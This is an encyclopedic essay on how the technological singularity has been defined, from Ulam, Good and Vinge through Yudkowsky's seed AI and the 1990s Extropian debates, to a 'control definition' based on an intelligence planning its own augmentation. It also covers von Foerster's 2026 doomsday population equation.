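# The technological singularity defined as an intelligence gaining control over its own augmentation

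## What people have meant by "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, which most writers tie to the arrival of minds more capable than human ones. They agree on little else. Some name a year, while others mean a rate of growth, a future that nobody alive today could foresee, or the moment when machines begin to design better machines. One version, called the "control definition" here, puts the singularity at the point where an intelligence can plan and carry out its own augmentation, making itself more capable. People had used the word for a long time, and rather confusedly, before anyone gave it this meaning, and many later disagreements come from that confusion.

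### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from negative numbers, is finite at zero, but its graph has a corner there and so has no definite slope. Mathematicians count that corner as a singularity too. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who gave the word its technological meaning, used this wider sense. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described a singularity as a place where some regularity property disappears, and added that nothing has to become infinite.

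Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. Most take this as a sign that the theory has broken down. A black hole also has an event horizon, a surrounding surface that no signal from inside can cross. People who talk about technology often conflate the two, using "singularity" to mean both a place where the rules fail and a place nobody can see into.

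The term also has an older physical sense. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible nudge determines which valley the rock rolls into. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites Maxwell to make the practical point that prediction fails at a singular point, but a small push just beforehand can have an enormous effect.

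### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of game theory and electronic computing. Ulam devotes one sentence to a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and everyday life were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

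That is the whole passage, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, so nobody can be sure which of them chose the word "singularity". Both would have known the technical term "essential singularity", a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so approaches no limit, not even infinity. Nobody knows whether Ulam had that in mind. A catchier definition, about progress becoming "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", is also attributed to von Neumann. Nikola Danaylov (2012) repeats it in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* but calls it "alleged", which seems wise, since Ulam's sentence has nothing about comprehension.

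Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good made the argument that most subsequent writers build on, though he didn't use the word "singularity". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

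The first half of this is nearly true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong. The machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take decades to do it, and Good's statement of the argument doesn't rule out either possibility.

Good did defend two smaller points. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because people can already make brains by having children. Good answered that if engineers could build a human-level machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. Good did not think this was much of an obstacle, because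 the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The reply was offhand, but it moved the argument from a machine that builds a successor to one that improves itself.

Vinge put the word and the argument together. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The passage that Danaylov reprints from it is mostly about a problem for science fiction writers. Vinge wrote that once there are intelligences greater than our own, history will have reached a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Writers had already run into this problem, and had to put a nuclear war between the present and any intelligible story set more than a century ahead.

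Ten years later he turned this into a forecast, for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
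- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Only the first route clearly involves machines alone. Vinge called the human side of the work intelligence amplification, and he thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

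Vinge expected progress to speed up sharply afterwards, and his reason came from biology. Natural selection is slow because it tests its designs in the world itself. People can run "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and they would presumably create more intelligent minds on an even shorter timescale. But Vinge did not think speed alone would produce this change. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock only "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

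Vinge's essay describes the essence of the singularity in two different ways. Commenting on Ulam's report, Vinge objects that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, and insists that superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity". A few pages later, he imagines a future in which hardware stalls because nobody can automate the design work, and writes that there would never be the intellectual runaway "which is the essence of the Singularity". A superhuman mind could exist without any runaway, for instance if the next improvement proved too hard for it. Throughout the essay, Vinge also keeps an idea from 1983, that our models fail at this point and what comes after is unknowable.

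### How the infinities came back

The term had several meanings by then, and the mathematical one gradually came back into use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, traced how this happened in a March 2000 letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. He was objecting to an article that had defined the singularity by the rapid pace of change and by graphs of processing power.

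By his account, the word "singularity" first described functions that go to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, and then, with Vinge, a breakdown in our ability to understand the future. People then tried to calculate when the breakdown would come. The most famous attempt compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the brain's processing power and arrived at 2035. Others asked what would happen afterwards. If computing speed doubles every two years with human researchers, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling might take one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so on paper the computers double in speed infinitely many times within four years.

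That curve at least had something to do with intelligence, unlike others such as a fit to world population that goes to infinity in 2029. People took the population curve for the same idea because it was futuristic and had a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Yudkowsky complained that any graph heading to infinity, for any reason, now passed for Vinge's singularity.

The letter is only a participant's recollection, and Yudkowsky admits that he had also speculated, "half-seriously", about the function going to infinity. But it agrees with what Vinge himself had been saying. In his 1998 reply to a group of critics, Vinge wrote that the greatest weakness of the term "singularity" was probably its suggestion of something going infinite, which he had never meant. One critic had proposed "the transcendence" as a replacement, which Vinge liked apart from its religious overtones.

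### The 1998 dispute over what Vinge meant

That exchange was the most serious early attempt to discuss a single version of the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) explains that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

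The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three things: verticality, a time when technology develops extremely fast; superintelligence, the creation of a greater-than-human mind; and unpredictability, a point beyond which we can foresee next to nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom granted that this was a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

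Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition. It is a stronger claim than it looks, because it denies that we can know anything about the later world. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could tell what any present action would lead to. Bostrom thought some things were predictable. For example, the builders of a superintelligence would influence its values, which would shape what it did with the world. Hanson similarly thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we looked, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction became impossible.

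Vinge replied that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He demoted verticality to a plausible side effect. His claim about understandability is much milder than his language of 1993, when he wrote of an opaque wall and the unknowable, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree. Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and simply have extraordinarily good intuition.

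Hanson was not satisfied. He and the philosopher Max More had mainly attacked the idea of very rapid change after the first superhuman minds, and that idea turned out not to be part of the concept. Before the two weeks were up, he conceded on the list that he had been wrong to expect a concept specific enough to focus a discussion. As far as he could tell, Vinge just meant that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but he kept them out of the definition and would not elaborate on or defend them.

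Hanson's complaint is a bit harsh, because Vinge did offer signs that someone could check. One was lasting technological unemployment, and another was a shift from conventional software engineering towards large systems best described in biological terms. But these are signs that superhuman intelligence is on its way. Hanson's complaint is fair in that they don't establish which later event would count as the singularity.

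### Three schools and nine meanings

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky divided discussion of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up further change, so the future will bring more change than we intuitively expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, Event Horizon, is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting the moves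 of the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could do that could play at its level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named I. J. Good and himself as advocates of the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until there are minds vastly more powerful than human ones.

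The three core claims support each other, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts both the Event Horizon claim that nobody can predict that far and the Intelligence Explosion claim that the trend would not continue once minds think at transistor speed.

Yudkowsky's classification of Vinge is open to question. Danaylov places Vinge equally in the second and third schools, which looks right for the 1993 essay because it describes an intellectual runaway. Yudkowsky's label suits the 1983 piece better.

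The most useful part of the essay is a test for definitions. An old Extropian document defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky does not dispute this definition, but he asks what makes that moment interesting apart from the definition, and what follows from it. He argues that a school of thought needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition".

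Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, had distinguished three varieties of singularity by the time of the 1998 discussion. His 2010 paper, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine, along with some of their proponents.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | Proponents on Sandberg's list |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
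| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| D. Superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | People today cannot predict what lies beyond rapid change or superhuman minds | Vinge |
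| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, such as posthumans or AI succeeding humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off more and more but grows unstable, until a crisis | Sornette, West |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
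| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Almost nobody defends the meaning in the last row, which is the closest to the textbook one. Sandberg regrets that the word has still led people to assume a literal infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He also notes that writers disagree about whether the important thing is a moment, a process or a long historical trend, and about whether it happens to one small group or to the entire economy.

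### Where the control definition fits

The control definition is closest to C, with something of B. Like the intelligence explosion, it involves a system that works on its own abilities, but it does not require strong feedback. An intelligence that planned and carried out its own augmentation would meet the control definition even if it gained only one per cent a year, which would not be an explosion. Self-improving technology is too broad to match the definition, because it includes toolmakers using good tools to make better ones, as they have for centuries, without any single intelligence planning its own improvement.

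It also differs from E because whether the future is intelligible depends on who is trying to understand it, while a system's ability to redesign itself does not depend on the observer. This difference came out in the 1998 discussion, when one participant suggested that the singularity is really a horizon, always ahead of the observer, since people who grow smarter can see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way, but he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change more like an embryo turning into a child.

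The idea is older than computers. In 1847 R. Thornton, the editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, worried about mechanical calculators in schools. Danaylov quotes him wondering whether such machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". Thornton was imagining a machine that plans changes to itself, a century before Good. A modern version closer to the control definition, also in Danaylov's collection, comes from the futurist John Smart. He expects technology to become "fully autonomous in its self-development", or to surpass humans in mental complexity, or to improve itself in what looks to us like an instant. If only one of these comes first, he expects the others soon after. The control definition is roughly the first of the three, without the prediction that the other two will follow.

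The idea of the singularity as an intelligence gaining control over its own augmentation is so far only a definition by Yudkowsky's test. To become a thesis, it needs premises about what an intelligence would do with that control and how hard each further gain would be. But it does clearly answer Bostrom's verbal question. By this definition, the singularity has happened once an intelligence gains that control, even if progress afterwards is neither very fast nor very hard to follow.

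## The singularity as control over one's own augmentation

The control definition fits in one sentence: the singularity is the point at which an intelligence can plan and carry out its own augmentation. "Augmentation" covers any change that makes the intelligence more capable, whether to its software, its hardware, its brain or a successor that it builds. The sentence breaks down into five conditions:

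- There is an intelligence.
- It has a usable model of what makes it capable.
- It forms a plan to raise that capability.
- It can carry the plan out.
- The result is a more capable intelligence.

### Which conditions are necessary

The word "can" in the definition refers to an ability, which an intelligence may have without using it. The machine in the story that Good discussed, which refuses to design its replacement because it would lose its job, would still have crossed the threshold if it had the skill and the means. Strictly, the condition about planning should therefore read "it can form a plan". The condition about results requires some success, since a change that makes the system worse is not an augmentation, but not every attempt has to work, just as surgeons can remove an appendix even though the operation occasionally goes wrong.

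An intelligence needs a self-model to plan its own improvement, because planning requires some idea of which changes would help. This condition looks the easiest to drop, since the definition never mentions it, and things can improve without a plan or a self-model. Natural selection made brains more capable with no model of a brain, and a program could copy itself with random changes and keep whichever copy scored best.

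An intelligence's control over its own augmentation doesn't have to be complete. In his essay *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky considers a mind that could see its own workings down to the lowest level. He expects that such a mind would rarely bring every computation to its attention, because doing so would take a huge number of further computations.

A more serious worry is that people already meet all five conditions. A student who decides to learn statistics knows roughly what she lacks, makes a plan, carries it out and becomes more capable. If that is enough for a singularity, one happened in prehistory. Hanson pointed out in 1996 that people, companies and nations can all change themselves.

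One answer, from *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), is that humans don't wire their own brains. Genes give rise to an algorithm that does the wiring, and it works at a different level from the person's own intelligence. Later, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky described learning as a weakly self-improving process, and distinguished consciously modifying the contents of a mind from consciously modifying its source code. By learning, the student changes the contents of her mind, perhaps deliberately, but not its source code. Reading "augmentation" as a change to the machinery keeps the definition from being trivial. The boundary is still blurry, because learning physically alters a brain too.

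### Recursion is a further claim

In recursive self-improvement, each gain makes the system better at producing further gains. None of the five conditions implies this. A system that found ten ways to improve itself, used them all and never found an eleventh would still have planned and carried out its own augmentation.

The computer scientist J. S. Hall makes a related point. Suppose humans, given enough time, can create an AI equal to a human. By assumption, that AI can create another at the same level. But it doesn't follow that either the human or the AI can improve itself without limit.

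Yudkowsky's 1998 analysis explains the effect of recursion by relating a system's intelligence, computing power, and efficiency. Efficiency is roughly how much intelligence the system gets from a given amount of computing power. In the short run, computing power is fixed, but a more intelligent system can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again.

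The outcome depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose, as a simplification, that every point of intelligence gained leads to k further points. A first gain of one point then produces 1 + k + k² + … points in all. If k is ½, the gains shrink toward zero and the total comes to two points. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky made the same distinction without assuming a constant ratio. He used "bottleneck" for the case where returns flatten out, and "Transcend Point" for the case where each increment yields an equal or greater one, or at least enough to keep the reaction going. A system could meet the control definition in either case.

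Yudkowsky thought that an AI would get stuck until it understood its own architecture, and that once it did, "it will go all the way", because it could then write new abilities or design better AIs instead of only tuning what it already had. But he called this "just a guess" and did not hold strongly to the idea that architecture was the last bottleneck.

### Clemmensen and Hanson in 1996

Most of the control definition had appeared on the Extropians list by 1996. Dan Clemmensen, a member of the list, later described himself as a "radical singulatarian". He believed he had lost his first paper on the subject until Damien Broderick, who had kept a copy, reposted it in 2002.

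Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, described technical progress as exponential growth that occasionally crosses a threshold and speeds up, as it did with the printing press and the computer. The singularity would differ from these earlier thresholds by letting us produce the equivalent of many more in quick succession. He expected it to occur when a technology-based entity became modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he defined intelligence as "technical creativity". Because the entity would itself be technology, it could use that creativity to "immediately increase its own capabilities".

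Clemmensen estimated that the entity would need a few hours at most to optimise its software across all the computers on the internet. It would then acquire companies and order new machine tools, which would take even a human-level mind no more than three weeks. He thought the first such entity would be a person and a computer working together, and that a joystick and a microphone would probably be enough for the person's input.

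That September he argued with Hanson about what superintelligences would want. Hanson quotes Clemmensen as suggesting that a superintelligence would probably have "conscious control" of its internal architecture. Hanson objected that rapid change is common in complex systems, but *useful* rapid change is much harder to achieve. On 22 September Clemmensen replied that people and corporations could do little to augment themselves, while a superintelligence with a substantial computer component was different because "the SI can understand itself and it can reprogram itself". This is his closest wording to the control definition because it includes both a self-model and the means of acting on it, though he still assumes that a superintelligence already exists.

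The next day Clemmensen explained that the computer mattered because people understood the basics of computing, and he thought a superintelligence could too. He said human attempts at self-augmentation had "no firm basis" because nobody understood the basics of human cognition. He saw primitive precursors in companies that used their own computers to develop the next generation, but thought these weren't focused on self-augmentation or tightly integrated enough for a runaway.

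This argument has a gap, because someone can understand a computer completely without knowing what makes a particular program running on it intelligent. Today's engineers know a neural network's hardware and training code in detail, but still can't explain much of what the trained network does. An AI that knew only as much about itself as its engineers do might be able to retrain itself with more data or more chips. That knowledge would be a usable self-model of a sort, but much less than self-understanding in Clemmensen's sense.

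Hanson instead doubted that the rate of progress in computing depended much on how clever the researchers were. If it did, he argued, companies would hire many more researchers or pay a higher premium for the brightest. He thought good ideas were plentiful and the main expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. The hiring argument is weaker than it looks, because even if cleverness matters, a company may limit its spending on researchers when rivals would copy their results.

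He also cited a real case, Douglas Engelbart's team at the research institute SRI, which in the early 1970s worked on its own augmentation as a matter of principle. By Hanson's account, the team invented the mouse, windows and the first full hypertext publishing environment, and was probably the most successful attempt of its kind. Yet it did not take off. Its inward focus made it hard to build tools that outsiders wanted to use, and its work survived mostly as ideas.

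Hanson nevertheless accepted that artificial intelligences would improve their own hardware and software, so the two men largely agreed that machines would gain control over their own augmentation. But Hanson expected this to bring a faster growth rate, not a "flash of super-accelerating growth".

Neither of them defined "singularity" as that ability. When a list member asked about the word in October 1997, Clemmensen answered that it was a point beyond which prediction is impossible because some sort of superintelligence has developed.

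### "Recursive intelligence amplification"

Yudkowsky was on the list at the same time, and his version of the singularity began with recursion. In a message of 17 November 1996, Hanson quoted him as saying that its essence is a feedback effect, in which the smarter a being is, the better it will be at inventing others that surpass it. Yudkowsky concluded from this that everything goes to infinity. Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness.

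Hanson's message is better evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 1996 than the essay people usually cite, Yudkowsky's (2001) *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. He first wrote the essay in 1996, but this version is dated May 2001. It opens with the question of what happens to the doubling of computing speed when AIs do the research, which is an argument about rates, not control.

Later that November, Yudkowsky proposed an outline for an article introducing the public to the singularity. The second of its fifteen points was "Recursive intelligence amplification". Hal Finney, another list member, answered that engineers were already using fast computers to design faster ones, and that this loop was why progress was exponential. Damien Sullivan thought the phrase conveyed the flavour of the singularity best, but warned that it might not convince anyone. People on the list did not agree that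 any intelligence amplification had happened yet, let alone that it would be recursive.

Finney's example shows that the phrase is far from the control definition, because a whole industry can be in a feedback loop without containing any intelligence that understands and redesigns itself.

### Seed AI

Control is much clearer in Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI", a term he says he invented. The term was in use by 7 September 1998, when he announced a long document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, also known as "The Art of Seed AIs". He had started writing it after Max More challenged the assumption that human-level AI implies superhuman AI.

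In November 1999 Yudkowsky defined a seed AI for the list as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It was meant to redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of the available hardware or could create nanotechnology. When someone asked what it meant for a program to "understand", Yudkowsky referred him to a section of the 1998 document on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

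Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, added that a seed AI would be "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself". His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to circuit design. But Yudkowsky had noted in 1998 that Eurisko couldn't program new domains for itself, and had cited this as a precedent for AIs getting stuck at that stage.

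The best-known definition of a seed AI appeared in print in 2007, in Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*: a seed AI is one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The date is misleading, because Yudkowsky told the SL4 list in 2006 that he had written the paper in 2002 and had since changed many of his opinions. The 1999 definition had "capable of" instead of "designed for", so it described what the system can do rather than what its builders intended. A seed AI that never worked would satisfy the later wording, but not the earlier one or the control definition.

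Also in 2007, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described a "self-improving AI" as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve. This is very nearly the control definition, and it does not mention recursion. But Omohundro, whom Cunningham also quotes, was defining a kind of AI, not the singularity.

Yudkowsky likewise distinguished the singularity from self-improvement. In September 1998, he described his conception of the singularity as Vinge's (unknowability, superhuman intelligence and changed rules) plus positive feedback. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he called it "simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence" and said that people who worked towards it could disagree about whether positive feedback was involved. He considered a seed AI the best way to reach the singularity. Under the control definition, the singularity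 is the arrival of the ability that distinguishes a seed AI, which is control over its own augmentation.

### Smart's autonomy and Turchin's metasystems

John Smart's definition is unusual in including technology becoming "fully autonomous in its self-development" as one thing the singularity might be. Danaylov reprints the full passage, which describes a "permanent and irreversible" change in technology some 20 to 140 years from now, depending on the theorist.

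Autonomy isn't quite control, though. A rainforest develops without anyone's help but plans nothing. An AI that designed and installed its own improvements would control its redesign, but it wouldn't be fully autonomous if it relied on people to make its chips. Smart is also describing technological change in general, which need not involve a single intelligence that plans it. The control definition doesn't require the change to be permanent, so a system that somebody switched off the next day would still have crossed the threshold.

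Control is central to an older theory, the "metasystem transition", which the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin introduced in a 1977 book. Sandberg explains it as the emergence of a higher level of organisation or control. Several systems join into a larger one, and a mechanism develops to coordinate them. The mechanism is rudimentary at first and becomes more effective as the parts specialise. Examples include single cells combining into multicellular organisms and animals forming societies.

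Gaining control over one's own augmentation resembles such a transition. An AI's abilities initially depend on an external design process run by its engineers. When the AI takes over that process, it gains control of something that used to control it. Neither idea requires a change in speed.

A metasystem transition, however, typically merges many systems, while a single program could meet the control definition alone. The transition also does not require a plan, since natural selection produced multicellular life without one. Sandberg adds that the theory is largely qualitative, and that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. The concept is therefore more useful as an analogy than as a test of whether a particular machine has crossed the threshold.

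### Two cases that separate control from superhuman intelligence

Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. An intelligence can be superhuman without being able to redesign itself, and the reverse is also possible, though many people would expect an intelligence that can redesign itself to be superhuman.

An AI no better than a competent human engineer could produce a slightly improved version of itself if it understood its own architecture and had access to its code and enough computing power to test changes. It would then meet the control definition, even though nobody had created a superhuman intelligence.

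Yudkowsky's 1998 analysis describes how such an AI might stay at human-level ability for some time. If its programmers did their work very efficiently, it might reach that level on modest hardware, with no further efficiency gains to make and no extra computing power available. It could then remain there through two or three doublings of computing power before advancing further. He put the upper limit on this delay at ten years.

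He also gave a reason to think this case is unlikely. He argued that an AI with all human abilities would also have a machine's speed and accuracy, so "human-level" AI would be superhuman from the start. He compared it to a Garry Kasparov who could wonder how to place a queen and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. This forecast may be right, but his seed AI would begin below human level. If it could redesign itself at that stage, it would gain control over its own augmentation before it became superhuman, though perhaps only a week before.

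The opposite case is a superhuman system that cannot augment itself. It might be better than any person at physics, law and strategy but have as little insight into its own workings as we have into our brains. Or it might understand its workings perfectly but lack the hardware to change them. Yudkowsky allowed for a "transhuman bottleneck" of this kind, though he thought it improbable. The paper *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* argues that artificial general intelligence may reach at least a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. Engineers could build the superhuman system themselves.

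Alternatively, the system might know how to improve itself but be denied access by its operators to its code and the computers it would need. The control definition includes carrying out the plan, so this system has not crossed the threshold. Someone could therefore bring about the singularity by giving it a password, without changing the machine. This sounds absurd, but it follows from the definition because control over augmentation, unlike intelligence, depends partly on the system's circumstances.

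### A threshold that names no year

Yudkowsky titled the article he outlined in 1996 "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Finney thought the date might work for dramatic impact but considered the timing very uncertain. Three years later, *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target for completing a seed AI and called 2005 preferable, though Yudkowsky said this was a deadline for beating more dangerous technologies, not the most likely date. All three years have passed without a singularity.

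When the singularity is defined by a threshold of ability, a missed date counts against the forecaster's timing but leaves open whether the event will happen, whereas an event defined as happening in 2025 would be ruled out once that year passed without it. Two people who expect the singularity in 2030 and 2060 can also know that they disagree about the same event, and can agree in advance on what would prove one of them right.

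The conditions let a forecaster track partial progress toward the singularity, which a predicted date alone does not. For example, an AI might be able to write a good plan for its own improvement years before it can carry one out. A forecaster who had expected a lack of good plans to be the main obstacle would then have a reason to revise the forecast, even though the AI had not yet reached the threshold.

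In April 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed several milestones for automation that work in this way, and Cunningham quotes three of them, none of which specifies a year. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely maintain some output without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. Applied to AI research, adequacy is closest to the control definition, because it requires only that the machines can make some progress by themselves, however slowly.

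The disadvantage is that a forecast that an intelligence will one day control its own augmentation can never be proved wrong if it gives no year, because the forecaster can always say "not yet." To make a prediction that others can check, the forecaster still has to attach a date or a probability to the threshold.

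## Definitions by date and by rate of growth

The main alternatives to the control definition identify the singularity with a year or a rate of growth. The two definitions are closely related, since people usually get the year by extending a growth curve until it reaches an impossible value. Neither requires an intelligence that improves itself, and one of the best-known curves of this kind is not about machines.

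### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day the human population would become infinite.

Most population models assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find it easier to keep its members alive. They let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

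dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

They estimated the constants a₀ and k from 24 published figures for world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the yearly increase roughly proportional to the square of the population. Solving the equation gives

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This curve typically missed the historical figures by about 7 per cent, which is good for two thousand years of guesswork about population.

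Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 and that the formula cuts it to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. A year before doomsday there would be 179 billion people. The formula also fails for the past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his colleagues pointed this out themselves.

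The choice of 13 November as the exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the real figure was about 3 billion. The cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, thinks the formula began to falter around 1993, whereas Sandberg says the population stopped fitting such curves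 after 1970.

The disagreement probably comes from comparing the formula with total population in one case and with the growth rate in the other. According to Our World in Data, population growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 per cent. But the population was already above the formula's curve in 1960, and the curve took another thirty years to catch up. Someone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have thought the formula was working, more than twenty years after the growth rate had begun to fall.

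When the predicted doomsday date came, the world had a little over 8 billion people. *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, gives the UN's projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised, since according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected society to develop a population regulator. Von Foerster's 1960 paper ends by proposing one, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. So Cohen's complaint that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children is a little unfair. Still, the 1960 paper calls such a regulator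 extraordinarily difficult to establish, and Rocha may credit von Foerster with more confidence than he had.

### How growth can reach infinity

Von Foerster's equation is one case of a more general one, which Sandberg discusses as a model of knowledge:

X' = gX^φ

X is whatever is growing, X' is how fast it increases, and g is a constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If φ is 1, X grows by the same percentage every year. That is ordinary exponential growth, which gets very large but is finite at every date. If φ is less than 1, the percentage falls as X grows. If φ is more than 1, the percentage rises as X grows, and X reaches infinity at a definite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Starting from X₀, it takes

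T = 1 / [(φ − 1) × g × X₀^(φ − 1)]

Suppose X starts at 1, g is 0.05 and φ is 1.5. Then T is 1 / (0.5 × 0.05), or 40 years. The table compares this with exponential growth from the same starting point.

| Year | X if φ = 1 | X if φ = 1.5 | Growth rate if φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% a year |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4 | 10% a year |
| 30 | 4.5 | 16 | 20% a year |
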